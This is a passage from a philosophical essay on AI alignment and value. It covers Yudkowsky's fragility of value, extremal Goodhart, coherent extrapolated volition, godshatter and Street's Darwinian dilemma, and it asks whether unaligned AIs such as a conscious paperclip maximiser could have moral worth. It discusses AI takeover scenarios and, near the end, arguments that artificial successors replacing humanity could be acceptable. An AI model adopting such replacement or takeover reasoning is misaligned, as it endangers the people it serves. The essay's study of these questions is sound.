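The human ability to revise values on reflection is a more promising difference, but whether a revision is an improvement depends on the values used to judge it. Petersen's example is Scrooge, who comes to value company over money, and most readers think he is better for it. The maximiser would resist any such change. But a machine that reflected for a thousand years, decided that paperclips were crude, and devoted itself to staples would also have improved by its new standard, as Scrooge has by his. We applaud Scrooge because he moved towards things we already cared about. Yudkowsky makes the general point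 in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that changing human morals for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion is itself in human brains.

It is also unclear whether reflection is unique to humans. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the first artificial minds to be messy and have no distinct goal, with their later behaviour depending on how they resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith quotes him and observes that human minds seem to fit the same description.

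The remaining difference is experience. People care whether things go well or badly for somebody, and a universe of paperclips is good for nobody, unless the machine that made them can enjoy it. This explains why the paperclips that spell out a description of a city are worthless, which no measure of order could explain. It also helps to explain why the maximiser gained no claim on us when we multiplied the numbers in its utility function. A child in pain has a claim on us that doesn't depend on any choice of scale, but a utility function of this kind represents what an agent would choose, and a machine could have one without feeling anything when it doesn't get what it would choose.

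An interest in experience isn't enough, since Caligula was interested in suffering. An agent must want lives to go well, and the four axioms can't require that because they don't dictate what an agent wants. A maximiser could understand all this perfectly and still have no reason, given its own goals, to spare anyone. But it couldn't give a reason that would move us either. No argument for valuing people or paperclips would persuade an agent regardless of what it valued, so the lack of such an argument is no reason to treat the two futures as equal.

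### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whoever shapes it has inherited human morality in detail, including what he calls metamorals, the standards by which people revise their morals. He distinguishes this from the claim that human values are complicated. A telephone directory is complicated but still useful with a page missing, whereas one wrong digit in a short telephone number connects the caller to a stranger. In his view, human values are complicated and, in some places, a small error would ruin them.

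In Yudkowsky's first example, a mind has every human value except the dislike of repetition, and it might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. In his second, a mind lacks the desire that experiences be about something real, so it might have the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. In his third, a machine makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a machine is possible.

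The boredom example may seem far-fetched, since any intelligent agent has a reason to try new things. But how many new things are worth trying depends on what the agent is trying them for. Suppose a mind has a trillion moments to fill. Each new kind of moment has a random quality between 0 and 1, and the mind can repeat any kind it has already tried. If it decides in advance to try k kinds and then repeat the best, its expected total is

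k × ½ + (10¹² − k) × k/(k + 1)

The trials average ½ each, and the best of k trials averages k/(k + 1). The total is highest when k is about 1.4 million. The mind therefore tries new things for roughly the first 1/700,000 of its moments, then repeats the best one for the rest of time. A person in its place would want something else long before the end, even if every alternative were slightly worse.

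Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that minds that stop exploring will lose to rivals that don't. This is a good objection where there are rivals and the world keeps changing, because a mind that has stopped learning will soon be out of date. It doesn't apply to a singleton that faces no remaining threats. Even under competition, the novelty that survives is the kind that helps to win, so an army might invent new weapons every year while giving its soldiers the same ration every day.

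Whether losing one value ruins the future depends largely on how the values combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of pleasure, novelty and contact with reality. An endless replay of a perfect and real moment scores 1, 0 and 1. Adding the scores gives two out of three, a disappointing future but still far better than any life so far, while multiplying them gives zero. Yudkowsky's examples persuade people who think the values multiply. He claims that more than one value works this way, but not that every value does, and it is hard to believe that losing the human sense of humour, for example, would make everything else worthless.

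Omitting a value is different from getting it slightly wrong. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with observing that Yudkowsky's cases are rather specific kinds of small difference. Each of them omits something entirely. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky also claims that slight errors would matter. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness took a thousand bytes, he expects that an AI working from a slightly altered copy would produce much less value, and that the loss would grow rapidly with each alteration.

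Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen. It is a version of the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops working once people aim at it. People who smile more are usually happier, so someone choosing between two holidays could sensibly pick the one with more smiling. A superintelligence that wanted as many smiles as possible would search every arrangement of matter, and would probably settle on something like tiny molecular smiley faces, an example Petersen borrows from Yudkowsky. Among arrangements that extreme, the number of smiles may be unrelated to happiness. We should then expect the chosen arrangement to be worth no more than one picked at random, and nearly all of those are worthless.

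The argument works if the link between the measure and real value breaks completely, but that need not always happen. A ruler of the galaxy who cared about all the right things but slightly overrated music would produce too much music, and few people would call that a lost future. Carlsmith accepts that the argument needs a much better account of when and why the link breaks. Until someone provides one, the claim that leaving out certain values would be disastrous is better supported than the claim that any small error would be.

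### Whether other people's values are any safer

If small differences in values do ruin the future, then differences between people are a problem too. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith points out that people's values do differ, and that the extremal Goodhart argument is not limited to machines. Some of his friends would be content with a universe that repeated the best experience for ever, or with experience machines. If they would still endorse these views after careful reflection, they are paperclip maximisers by the standard of Yudkowsky's values.

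Human moral theories agree mostly about familiar cases, because people built the theories to fit those cases. Alexander compared them to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for several stops and end in different cities. Utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians all condemn stealing from the poor. But Alexander suggested that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone sing hymns for ever in giant cubes of semi-precious stone. Carlsmith's own example is classical and negative utilitarians, who think alike and often belong to the same communities. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, so their ideal universe is full of bliss, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible, so theirs is empty.

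A strict negative utilitarian would find nothing wrong with a finished universe of unfeeling paperclips, because it would contain no suffering. So not every human value system rejects the maximiser's future, and people who appeal to human values against it have to say which values they mean.

Taken further, this distrust implies, absurdly, that each person should fear everyone else's rule and even their own future rule, since they might read a book or fall in love and then want something slightly different. They could safely trust only their present self to govern the universe. Carlsmith presents this as where certain assumptions lead, not as his own view. He expects that a great many people, given that much power, would create something far better than paperclips.

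I think he is right about that, because human values usually share parts, so one person's best universe is better than a random one by another person's standards. Someone who prizes friendship would regret a universe that held only solitary bliss, but they would still prefer it to a universe of wire, because somebody in it is happy. A paperclip maximiser's ideal universe doesn't overlap with ours in this way. The argument from small differences treats partial loss of value the same as total loss, but differences between people probably often lead to only partial loss.

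Diminishing returns also make sharing easier. Suppose two people each value a share s of the galaxies at √s. If they split the galaxies equally, each gets about 71 per cent of the value of ruling alone, so neither has much reason to risk a war for the rest. Two agents whose values are proportional to resources would get only 50 per cent each. Diminishing returns are not unique to human values, though. Carlsmith asks whether we could give an AI values that level off too, which would make it easier to share with the AI.

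He concludes that much of the danger comes from the absolute power in these examples. People have never shared one utility function, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and other checks keep anyone from imposing theirs on the rest. A reader of his essay similarly argued that if adding agents with different values were bad for us in itself, we would have to regret ordinary population growth, which most of us have no reason to do. But dividing power is not enough. Carlsmith imagines a world in which staple maximisers and drawing-pin maximisers trade and fight, with a balance of power but possibly no people. Those who care about people therefore need at least enough power to protect them.

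### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is also his answer to whose values a superintelligence should follow. He distinguished a person's volition from their present decision. For example, if you choose box A because you think it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, there is a sense in which you want box B. The machine would look for the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky thought the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

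The proposal deals with the difficulty of describing human values. The machine finds the values in people, so nobody has to write a list that might leave out boredom. The proposal also deals with part of Carlsmith's challenge, since no single person's wishes would rule. If he and Yudkowsky would agree about experience machines after enough thought, their present disagreement is not a problem for this approach.

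It is an open question whether people's values would converge after reflection. Carlsmith describes the hope that most people's would as strong, convenient and so far undefended. The values people reach may depend on which arguments they hear first, or on which version of themselves they want to become. If hardly any of their wishes cohered, a cautious machine would do very little. That would be far better than turning the world into paperclips, but it might leave humanity without a singleton to prevent the next disaster.

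A machine that acts on the extrapolation and accepts no correction also has to get the extrapolation right. Yudkowsky has since described this challenge as building an AI ruler that wants exactly what we would want on reflection, so that we could safely let it optimise every galaxy. He contrasts it with building an AI that doesn't want exactly what we want, but still refrains from killing us and seizing the galaxies. Carlsmith remarks that no human obviously meets the standard set for the ruler.

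Petersen notes that the idea comes close to some respected theories of what makes actions right, including John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements until the two are consistent. But an engineer could run the same procedure on a population of paperclip maximisers, and with more knowledge and more time to think, they would all still want to maximise paperclips.

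## Godshatter and whether it answers the objection

A procedure that works out what people would want on reflection has to start from what they want now. Yudkowsky calls these present desires godshatter because of his account of how people came to have them.

The word "godshatter" comes from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). A dying superintelligence forces information and patterns of thought into a man's brain, which can barely hold them, and he later uses them to destroy its killer. In Yudkowsky's version, natural selection, which he nicknames the blind idiot god, takes the superintelligence's place, and the fragments are the desires it left in everyone. The fragments in the novel still serve the superintelligence's purpose, but natural selection has no purposes, so human desires don't carry out anyone's plan.

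### From one criterion to many desires

*Thou Art Godshatter*, which Yudkowsky published on 13 November 2007, starts from the fact that natural selection makes a gene common only if it leaves more copies than its rivals do. It can leave them through its bearer's children or through other relatives, who may carry the same gene. Biologists call the total inclusive genetic fitness. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

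rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for full sisters. If an animal gives up one offspring so that her sister can raise three more, the gene spreads, because ½ × 3 is more than 1. If she gives up two, it declines. Nothing else counts, not even survival. Yudkowsky's example is an animal with steel skin, which gains nothing by it in evolutionary terms if it ends up reproducing 1 per cent less.

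We might expect natural selection to build creatures that care about inclusive fitness and nothing else. Yudkowsky imagines that such creatures would have sex only to conceive, and would eat because they had worked out that starved animals don't reproduce. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren until they became a net drain on the family, and would then kill themselves. These creatures wouldn't need hunger or curiosity as separate drives. If they knew that idle investigation often turns up something useful, they would investigate for that reason.

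Yudkowsky gives several reasons why people are not like this, one of which is ignorance. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and biologists have only recently understood how exchanging favours or making costly displays can raise it. An ancestor who tried to maximise fitness without this knowledge would have failed badly.

Most animals also can't plan across seasons. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which keeps the animal alive through winter so it can mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal doesn't have to foresee any of this if apples taste good. Selection therefore favoured brains that immediately rewarded things that led, much later and on average, to more descendants.

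Finally, animals had enjoyed food and sex for millions of years before our ancestors could plan towards distant goals. A human programmer would have replaced these old rewards with a single goal and a list of facts about how to reach it. Natural selection works through small changes to what already exists, and directing the new ability to plan at the old rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them. Yudkowsky concludes that this left humans with many separate desires instead of a single goal.

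Fourteen years later, a commenter added a reason that Yudkowsky had not stressed. Working out how every mouthful will affect one's descendants takes a lot of thought, and a creature that tried would soon have to rediscover simple rules, such as avoiding severe pain. If that is right, even a competent designer might have given people many separate desires.

Each reward depended on a link between something people enjoyed and the number of their descendants. People still want these things where the link has broken:

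| Desire | How it once led to more descendants | How people satisfy it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet food | Ripe fruit gave energy to store for winter | Chocolate, or sweeteners that contain no energy |
| Sex | Conception | Sex with contraception |
| Love for one's children | Children carry their parents' genes | Adoption |
| Loyalty to friends | Allies returned favours and frightened off enemies | Dying for a friend |
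| Curiosity | Inquisitive ancestors left more descendants | Studying galaxies that nobody will visit |

Contraception is a less clear example than Yudkowsky made it seem. Several readers pointed out that sex also bonds human couples, who have to cooperate for years because children grow up slowly. Sex that can't lead to conception may therefore still do part of what it evolved to do. But a couple who use contraception all their lives and never have children gain no fitness from their bond, yet they still enjoy each other's company.

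The examples of adoption and friendship come from *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky published in July 2008. One speaker keeps asking the other how a cruel process could have produced love. The hardest case is Mohandas Gandhi, who tried to serve people whether or not they served him. The second speaker traces Gandhi's conduct to several evolved abilities and tendencies, including the ability to argue about what should be done, a sense of fairness, empathy, and a preference for simple principles. Together with competition between ideas, these led to the principle that you should not hurt people. The first speaker complains that this could explain any behaviour at all. The criticism is fair, because a similar list could account for a conqueror. The theory explains why people like sugar much better than it explains why they hold a particular moral principle.

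### What the explanation contributes

The theory answers part of Alphaceph's challenge by explaining why people want so much besides organisation. Their ancestors needed food, mates, allies, children and knowledge, and a separate desire evolved for each. Stuart Armstrong, a reader of *Thou Art Godshatter*, noted that this would explain why formal moral systems either are hideously complicated or leave out something important. Yudkowsky replied that this was his hidden point. A theory on which only order matters is about as simple as a moral system can be, so we should expect it to leave out a great deal.

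The explanation also changes how we should see the goddess. People like order. They straighten pictures, admire crystals and enjoy watching a crowd move in step. This liking is presumably a shard too, one that evolved in the same ancestral conditions as the love of children. Someone who dismisses that love as an accident of evolution, but then compares the two singletons by how well they organise matter, has discarded most of the shards and kept one, though the history gives no reason to keep that one.

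The godshatter account gives no reason to keep the better shards either. Ancestors who took revenge, envied their neighbours and distrusted strangers probably left more descendants as a result, at least in some conditions, so evolution can explain cruelty as well as mercy. When people decide that mercy should shape the future instead of cruelty, they appeal to other things they care about, such as fairness or the victim's pain.

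### Whether a taste for novelty is enough

Near the end of *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky turns from explaining human desires to using them as a standard. People evolved tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge, and pursuing fitness alone doesn't satisfy those tastes. He asks whether we should fill a billion galaxies with maximally efficient replicators, and clearly expects us to say no. We would reject a universe of paperclips by the same standard. Because we already have these tastes, the standard doesn't need a goddess or a law of physics to support it.

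The standard explains why a finished universe of paperclips seems dull, but the maximiser's work could be varied and inventive until it was done. A spectator who cared only about ingenuity might enjoy watching all of it and lose interest only when the last factory shut down. Most of us would be appalled long before then by what had happened to the people.

Single-mindedness is also not always a fault. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that the people we most admire are often unusually committed to one or two passions. Few people would call a mathematician's life worthless because she thinks about almost nothing except prime numbers. Perhaps her devotion seems acceptable because other people supply the friendship and music she ignores, whereas the maximiser leaves nobody to supply them. In that case, we object to the loss of friendship and music rather than to single-mindedness itself.

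Yudkowsky remarks that human curiosity also responds only to particular features of problems, because only some kinds of inquiry helped our ancestors. A machine could therefore produce endless novelty that would bore us, such as new ways to bend wire. Even novelty that held our attention could be cruel. A taste for novelty can explain why a good future should be varied, but we also need kindness to judge whether a future is good, and using both means judging it by human values as a whole.

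### Whether a goal's history can justify it

A long history does not by itself entitle human values to shape the future, since a tapeworm's appetites have a history as long as ours and hardly anyone thinks they should shape it. A defender of human values might point out that our desires have been forming since the first replicator, which *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* dates to about 3.85 billion years ago, while the maximiser's goal came from one mistake in a laboratory. But that goal also has a complete causal history, which runs through its programmers and their evolution back to the same replicator.

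Yudkowsky's own example of a bad future shows that he doesn't rely on history. James Miller, a reader of *Thou Art Godshatter*, asked whether descendants whose genes made them maximise fitness would come to dominate the galaxies. Another reader pointed to the Laestadians, a religious movement in which families of ten children are common, as a sign of how this might start. If people who want many children for their own sake have more of them, selection could slowly merge the many separate human desires back into one goal.

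A commenter called Unknown asked what would be wrong with our descendants caring only about fitness. Such creatures, Unknown said, might laugh at us for following a random collection of desires that we have only by accident. Yudkowsky answered that a humanity without art, fun or love would horrify him, and that he would do everything in his power to prevent it. These descendants would have an even longer evolutionary history than ours, so if such a history gave desires their authority, their desires would have at least as good a claim as ours. Yudkowsky objects to them because of what they would do with the future.

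Other readers used the history against human desires. One argued that part of the brain's job is to reassemble our scattered desires into evolution's aim of grandchildren, and that people whose brains haven't done this should consider whether they are faulty. But a thing is faulty only if it fails at something it is supposed to do, and nobody ever intended people to have grandchildren. As another commenter pointed out, inclusive fitness isn't the goal of anything, because only minds have goals and evolution doesn't have a mind.

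A third reader trusted evolution more, arguing that it has reliably made the world more complicated, interesting and good. Yudkowsky's examples from nature make such trust difficult. Old elephants starve when their last teeth wear out, and a dying gazelle feels pain that can no longer help its genes. He also cites an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles from small populations, and says the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female ones. Carlsmith looked up the paper and could not find that result. But the elephants alone show that selection doesn't prevent suffering just because the suffering is pointless.

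Yudkowsky admits that his taste for novelty came from the same blind process as everything else, and he ends by asking, "So what?" That is the right response to anyone who thinks the origin of a desire discredits it, and an equally good one to anyone who thinks the origin justifies it. We shouldn't condemn the maximiser's goal because it began as a programmer's mistake, since we would be grateful if a similar mistake had produced a machine that loved children.

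### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Many people want firmer support for their values than evolved feeling. They believe friendship really is better than paperclips, and would be even if nobody had ever thought so. Philosophers call this realism about value. If evolution had given us some ability to detect facts about value, our desires would be evidence about what is good, while a goal that came from a programming error would not.

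Sharon Street, who invented the example of Hortense and her Tuesday operation, argued in 2006 that realists will struggle to defend this idea. Her premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People widely believe that they should care for their children, return favours and avoid pain, as we would expect of creatures whose ancestors left many descendants. In her "Darwinian dilemma", Street asks the realist how this influence relates to the independent facts about value.

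If evolution shaped our values in ways unrelated to the truth about value, they are very unlikely to have ended up near it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. As a rough illustration, suppose selection shaped our answers to twenty independent yes-or-no questions about value, and each answer had an even chance of being right. The chance that all twenty were right would be about one in a million. Careful thought wouldn't necessarily correct the errors, because we test each belief about value against others that selection also influenced.

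The realist could say instead that there is a relation, because ancestors who recognised truths about value did better. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one. Parents who felt strongly that they should feed their children had more surviving children, and would have even if there were no independent fact that they should. The simpler hypothesis therefore explains the feeling without the extra facts. Eyesight differs because an ancestor who saw a leopard and ran had an advantage only if there really was a leopard, so we can't explain why sight evolved without mentioning the things people saw.

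The philosopher David Enoch replied on behalf of realism in 2010, starting from the assumption that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, then evolution pushed our ancestors towards roughly true beliefs about value when it pushed them to value things that helped them survive, even though it could not detect the truth. This would explain why our beliefs match the truth without appealing to luck. But this explanation assumes that survival is good, and Street's challenge was to show why we should trust beliefs like that one. A paperclip maximiser could assume that paperclips are good, note that its programmers made it value paperclips, and conclude that it had been built to recognise the truth.

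Realists can answer that everyone has to start from some beliefs about value, so it is unreasonable to ask them to defend theirs without using any. Many philosophers find this persuasive. But the realist is then relying on human judgements to show that human judgements are reliable, which is no less circular than Yudkowsky's approach.

Realism would also be less reassuring here than it seems. If facts about value don't depend on us and our evolved feelings don't track them, those facts could be almost anything, and the best possible universe might be made of paperclips. Street rejects realism. She holds that things have value because creatures value them, so what an agent has reason to do depends on that agent's own attitudes. On this view, a perfectly coherent maximiser has good reason to turn us into paperclips, even though we have good reason to stop it.

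### The pebblesorters and the meaning of "right"

Yudkowsky also thinks that we can't find a standard outside all minds, but he doesn't conclude that the maximiser's view of what is right is as good as ours. He explains why in a series of posts from the summer of 2008. The easiest to follow is the August parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*.

The Pebblesorters are a species whose only passion is making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They can't say what makes a heap correct. Heaps of 23 and 29 have always seemed fine to them. A great leader once declared that 91 was correct, and for centuries his followers built heaps of 91, until the best-educated Pebblesorters came to feel that this was wrong. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, an argument nearly everyone found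 convincing.

The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, a whole number greater than 1 divisible only by 1 and itself. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. The Pebblesorters have followed this pattern all their lives without seeing it. Yudkowsky thinks people are in much the same position with morality. They can often tell that an act is wrong without being able to state the rule, and they argue most about large and unfamiliar cases.

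The Pebblesorters are about to build an artificial intelligence. Most of them aren't worried, because smarter creatures have always built better heaps, and they can't imagine a planet-sized mind foolish enough to build a heap of 8. The joke relies on the orthogonality thesis, since the machine would understand prime numbers far better than they do but might have no interest in heaps.

The parable also illustrates Yudkowsky's view of moral language. In *The Meaning of Right* (July 2008), he proposes to explain the word "should" by asking how a certain mental procedure feels from the inside. When people ask whether something is right, they apply an enormously complicated test, H, that none of them could write down. H depends on things like whether people live, suffer, love one another and get a fair chance. When Pebblesorters ask whether a heap is correct, they apply a much simpler test, P,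 which depends only on whether the number of pebbles is prime.

H and P are different questions, so their answers don't conflict. People can agree that a heap of 13 passes P, since 13 is prime, without feeling any duty to collect pebbles, and a Pebblesorter who fully understood that torture fails H could agree and go back to sorting. On Yudkowsky's view, then, the maximiser calculates which action leads to the most paperclips, usually correctly, and doesn't hold a rival opinion about what is right.

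This view allows for mistakes. The followers who built heaps of 91 were wrong by their own standard, because 91 is not prime. If every Pebblesorter took a drug that made 91 feel correct, it would still be 7 × 13. Similarly, if every human took a drug that made them enjoy cruelty, they would start applying a different test, which cruelty would pass, but cruelty would still fail H, the test we now mean when we call it wrong. Yudkowsky can therefore say that slavery was wrong even when most people accepted it, provided that their own values would have condemned it after enough thought and knowledge.

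*The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* applies the same idea to our amazement that evolution produced love and a sense of beauty. We judge evolution's products with values that evolution gave us, so it is hardly surprising that we like some of them. This would seem a coincidence only if we expected a mind without any values, which Yudkowsky calls a "ghost of perfect emptiness", to admire love too. In the essay's dialogue, the first speaker tries to persuade this ghost that altruism gives life a higher meaning. The second replies that this argument only appeals to slightly different human values, which the ghost also lacks.

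This is Yudkowsky's best answer to Alphaceph's objection. The goddess isn't neutral, even if she has no preference between the two singletons. Her one preference is for order, whereas a perfectly empty ghost would care about neither people nor order. We are free to share or reject that preference, and her indifference between the singletons need not concern us any more than a Pebblesorter's complaint that neither government has promised to build heaps of 101.

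### Why critics call this circular or relativist

Critics find it suspicious that human values are good when judged by human values. Every agent's values could pass the same test. The paperclip maximiser's utility function gives its highest score to a universe of paperclips, and the Pebblesorters approve of their own taste in heaps. If every set of values comes first by its own standard, the test gives us no reason to choose one over another.

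The criticism is correct, but Yudkowsky replies that nobody can do better, because any argument for a basic value has to use some value as a premise. People already accept something similar in other areas. They rely on memory, for example, even though they can't check it without using it. If I check a memory against a diary, I still have to remember that I wrote the diary and what the words in it mean.

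The comparison is limited, though, because reality doesn't correct values the way missing a train corrects someone's memory of the timetable. Yudkowsky himself argued this about utility functions.

Yudkowsky's more convincing reply is that people don't usually defend what they value by mentioning their values. If someone drags a child off a railway line, the justification is that the child is alive. Adding that humans evolved to care about children would make the justification worse, because it would suggest that the child's death wouldn't have mattered if evolution had gone differently. Our evolved psychology explains why we notice the danger and act on it, but the reason for acting is what would happen to the child.

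A reader of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* wasn't satisfied with this kind of answer, arguing that there is no particular reason to use one test instead of another, and that if nothing matters, it doesn't matter if we are made into paperclips. People can have reasons to care even though no reason would move every possible mind. Someone who would be killed for their atoms has an excellent reason to care, as do their friends.

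The charge of relativism is that Yudkowsky has only shown what is right for humans. He answers that what is right doesn't vary from planet to planet, because "right" always refers to H when we use it. If Pebblesorters land on Earth, it still isn't right for them to crush a school to make gravel, even if they feel no need to avoid it. This is better than simple relativism, under which crushing the school would be right for them and wrong for us.

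But Yudkowsky gets this result partly by reserving the word "right" for the human test. A Pebblesorter philosopher could likewise fix the meaning of "correct" as P and announce that correctness doesn't vary from planet to planet. Both claims would be true, but neither would give the other side a reason to stop following its own test. The account also works best if all humans mean the same test by "right". If their deepest standards differ, two people who disagree about experience machines might each be correct about their own test, and Yudkowsky would face the same relativism among humans that he avoided between species.

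Yudkowsky addressed the practical side of the problem in his story "Three Worlds Collide", which Carlsmith describes. Humans meet an alien species that eats its own conscious children and considers this the core of morality. The aliens have kept the practice though they could now change it, and the human word "good" translates into their language as "to eat children". On his theory of meaning, the humans and the aliens don't really contradict each other when one calls the practice wrong and the other calls it good. But the humans want the children to live and the aliens want to eat them, so they still have a conflict to settle.

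Some critics will say this isn't enough, because when we call the aliens wrong we mean that they have a reason to stop, whether or not they care. The philosophers J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce agree that moral judgements imply this kind of absolute authority, but they think nothing has it, so they conclude that all moral judgements are in error. *The error in the error theory* (2008) accepts that nothing has absolute authority but denies that moral judgements depend on it. It argues that their truth depends on relations instead, and that even if people widely assumed absolute authority, that wouldn't make it part of what moral words mean.

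That defence helps Yudkowsky because it allows "a universe of paperclips would be terrible" to be true even though no argument could make the maximiser care. It will disappoint anyone who wanted morality to bind the maximiser as well. If they reject the defence, they face Street's dilemma, since a standard that binds every mind would have to come from somewhere other than our evolved attitudes, and they would need to explain how we came to know about it.

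In practice, Street and Yudkowsky differ less than their terms suggest. Street says the coherent maximiser has reason to make paperclips, while Yudkowsky says its actions are efficient for making paperclips but not right. Both would predict the same behaviour from it and could consistently support stopping it.

### A machine made of shards

Yudkowsky values the splintering of one goal into a thousand, as well as its results. He says that being a thousand shards of desire is at least not boring. Readers can easily take this to mean that people matter because they have many desires, whereas the maximiser has only one. If so, an AI with many desires should matter too.

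One reader remarked that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, "has many desires too". It valued a knight at about three pawns, gave pawns more value as they advanced, and favoured control of the centre. Most people won't grant it any moral standing for that. The programmers put these preferences in only to help it win, which is one reason to deny that they were real desires. But our taste for sugar has a roughly similar origin. It began as a means to reproduction and became a desire in its own right only because nothing made us drop it when it stopped helping.

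A closer parallel would be a factory that breeds robots for a million generations and copies only the ones that make the most paperclips. The early robots are too simple to understand what a paperclip is, so the successful ones are those that happen to enjoy the gleam of steel, the click of a wire cutter, and the company of robots that hum at the same pitch. Later generations are intelligent enough to plan how to get more of what they enjoy. They invent a cutter that clicks beautifully without any wire in it, which is their equivalent of contraception, and they develop a taste for new and complicated clicks. When they finally learn that the factory was selecting for paperclip production, they see no fun in making paperclips all day.

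Nearly everything in Yudkowsky's account of people also applies to these robots. A single criterion shaped them, but they ended up with varied desires that no longer serve it, including a desire for novelty that makes them find the criterion dull. If godshatter is a reason for our desires to shape the future, it is equally a reason for theirs to do so. Yet if the robots took over, they might fill the galaxies with clicking, humming and polished steel, and extract the iron from our bodies.

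We could accept the result and say that the robots' future would be nearly as good as ours. We would still object to the original maximiser, but only because it has a single goal. Its designers could meet that objection by adding 999 random goals, but hardly anyone would think that lead spheres and seven-sided crystals made up for the loss of humanity.

Most people will instead look for a difference between the robots and us, and may ask whether the robots feel anything. If nobody enjoys the clicking, it is as empty as the paperclips. If the robots do enjoy it, their future is probably worth something. But a creature with a single desire can also enjoy or suffer, so experience matters here rather than the number of shards.

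People may also point to what each species desires. Our desires include wanting other people to be happy, to be free and to know the truth, while the robots care about steel, clicks and humming companions. Yudkowsky would give this reason, which fits his theory of what "right" means. The robots could make the same kind of argument against us, complaining that humans waste steel on bridges and don't appreciate clicks. An observer without values would see both species arguing in the same way, but would have no reason to want them treated equally, because fairness is also a value.

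So the parity problem defeats one use of godshatter, which is to argue that our desires deserve to shape the future because there are many of them or because a blind process splintered them. The problem is much less serious for someone who says that friendship and happiness are worth having, and uses godshatter only to explain why humans were able to see this. That person can still prefer the humanitarian singleton, but has to judge an unfamiliar mind by what it cares about and what its life is like. The robots already share some of our tastes, since they seek out companions and enjoy variety. If one of them also grieved when a companion broke down, it would be hard to say that nothing we value had survived.

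## The view that minds unlike ours could make the future good

If a robot can grieve for a companion, a future without people need not be worthless. Many writers accept this but still deny that a future full of paperclips would be good. They hold that some artificial minds would be worthy successors to humanity even if they didn't share human values, but they disagree about how to recognise such minds.

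### Somebody to enjoy it

The most common test is whether anyone in the future would feel anything. Bostrom imagined a society with advanced technology and great wealth but no conscious beings, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Its machines could trade, keep contracts and build intricate cities, but nothing would go well or badly for any of them.

An unconscious paperclip maximiser fails this test, but a conscious one might pass. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* imagines a civilisation of paperclip maximisers that take conscious satisfaction in making more clips. The essay argues that a luxury wristwatch is not obviously a worthier thing to want than a paperclip, and that in both cases the satisfaction is what counts. A total utilitarian therefore has no direct reason to care whether machines share human preferences, but does have reason to care whether they have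 feelings or preferences of their own and whether their lives go well.

The essay also argues that consciousness is likely to be fairly common among advanced machines. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet the last ancestor octopuses share with humans was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If that belief is right, consciousness has probably evolved more than once, in very different nervous systems, which is some evidence that it isn't a rare accident. But both lines of animals had to find food and avoid injury, and a machine built for other purposes might lack whatever those pressures produced.

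Even if the maximiser is conscious, its future may not contain much feeling. It values only paperclips, so it will run only as many minds as the work requires. Suppose it devotes a millionth of its matter to conscious minds, while a humanitarian civilisation with the same amount of matter devotes a hundredth. The civilisation then has 10,000 times as much matter in minds, and the maximiser's share falls to zero when it dismantles its last factories. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly doubts that a large amount of worthwhile experience would arise if nobody was trying to create it.

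The feelings might also be bad ones. Pain steers animals away from harm, and something like pain might be the most efficient way for a maximiser to control its worker machines. Its goal would give it no reason to avoid using pain. Anyone who thinks pleasure makes a future better should also think suffering makes it worse, so a paperclip empire that can feel could be worse than one that can't.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that people aren't trying to fill the universe with happy minds either. They breed huge numbers of animals to eat, preserve wild places with little thought for the animals that suffer there, and spend their money mostly on themselves and their families. Machines that served human wishes might therefore create conscious minds only when this was an efficient way to produce something else. This description of people is largely fair, and it shows that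 a utilitarian can't take the value of a human future for granted. It does less to support the case for a paperclip maximiser, because people at least want some lives to go well, starting with their own children's.

The philosopher Derek Shiller has defended replacing humanity with artificial creatures. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* offers an argument that could support this position. It describes people who would delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. They seem to value the species above the people in it, which the essay rejects as speciesism, or discrimination by species. The essay still regards extinction caused by AI as bad, mainly because everyone alive at the time would die.

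But people can oppose replacement without being speciesist. Hardly anybody would let a government kill the inhabitants of a gloomy town to make room for cheerful settlers, and both groups are human. The sentience test compares the lives in two futures but leaves out how one population took the other's place.

### AIs as descendants

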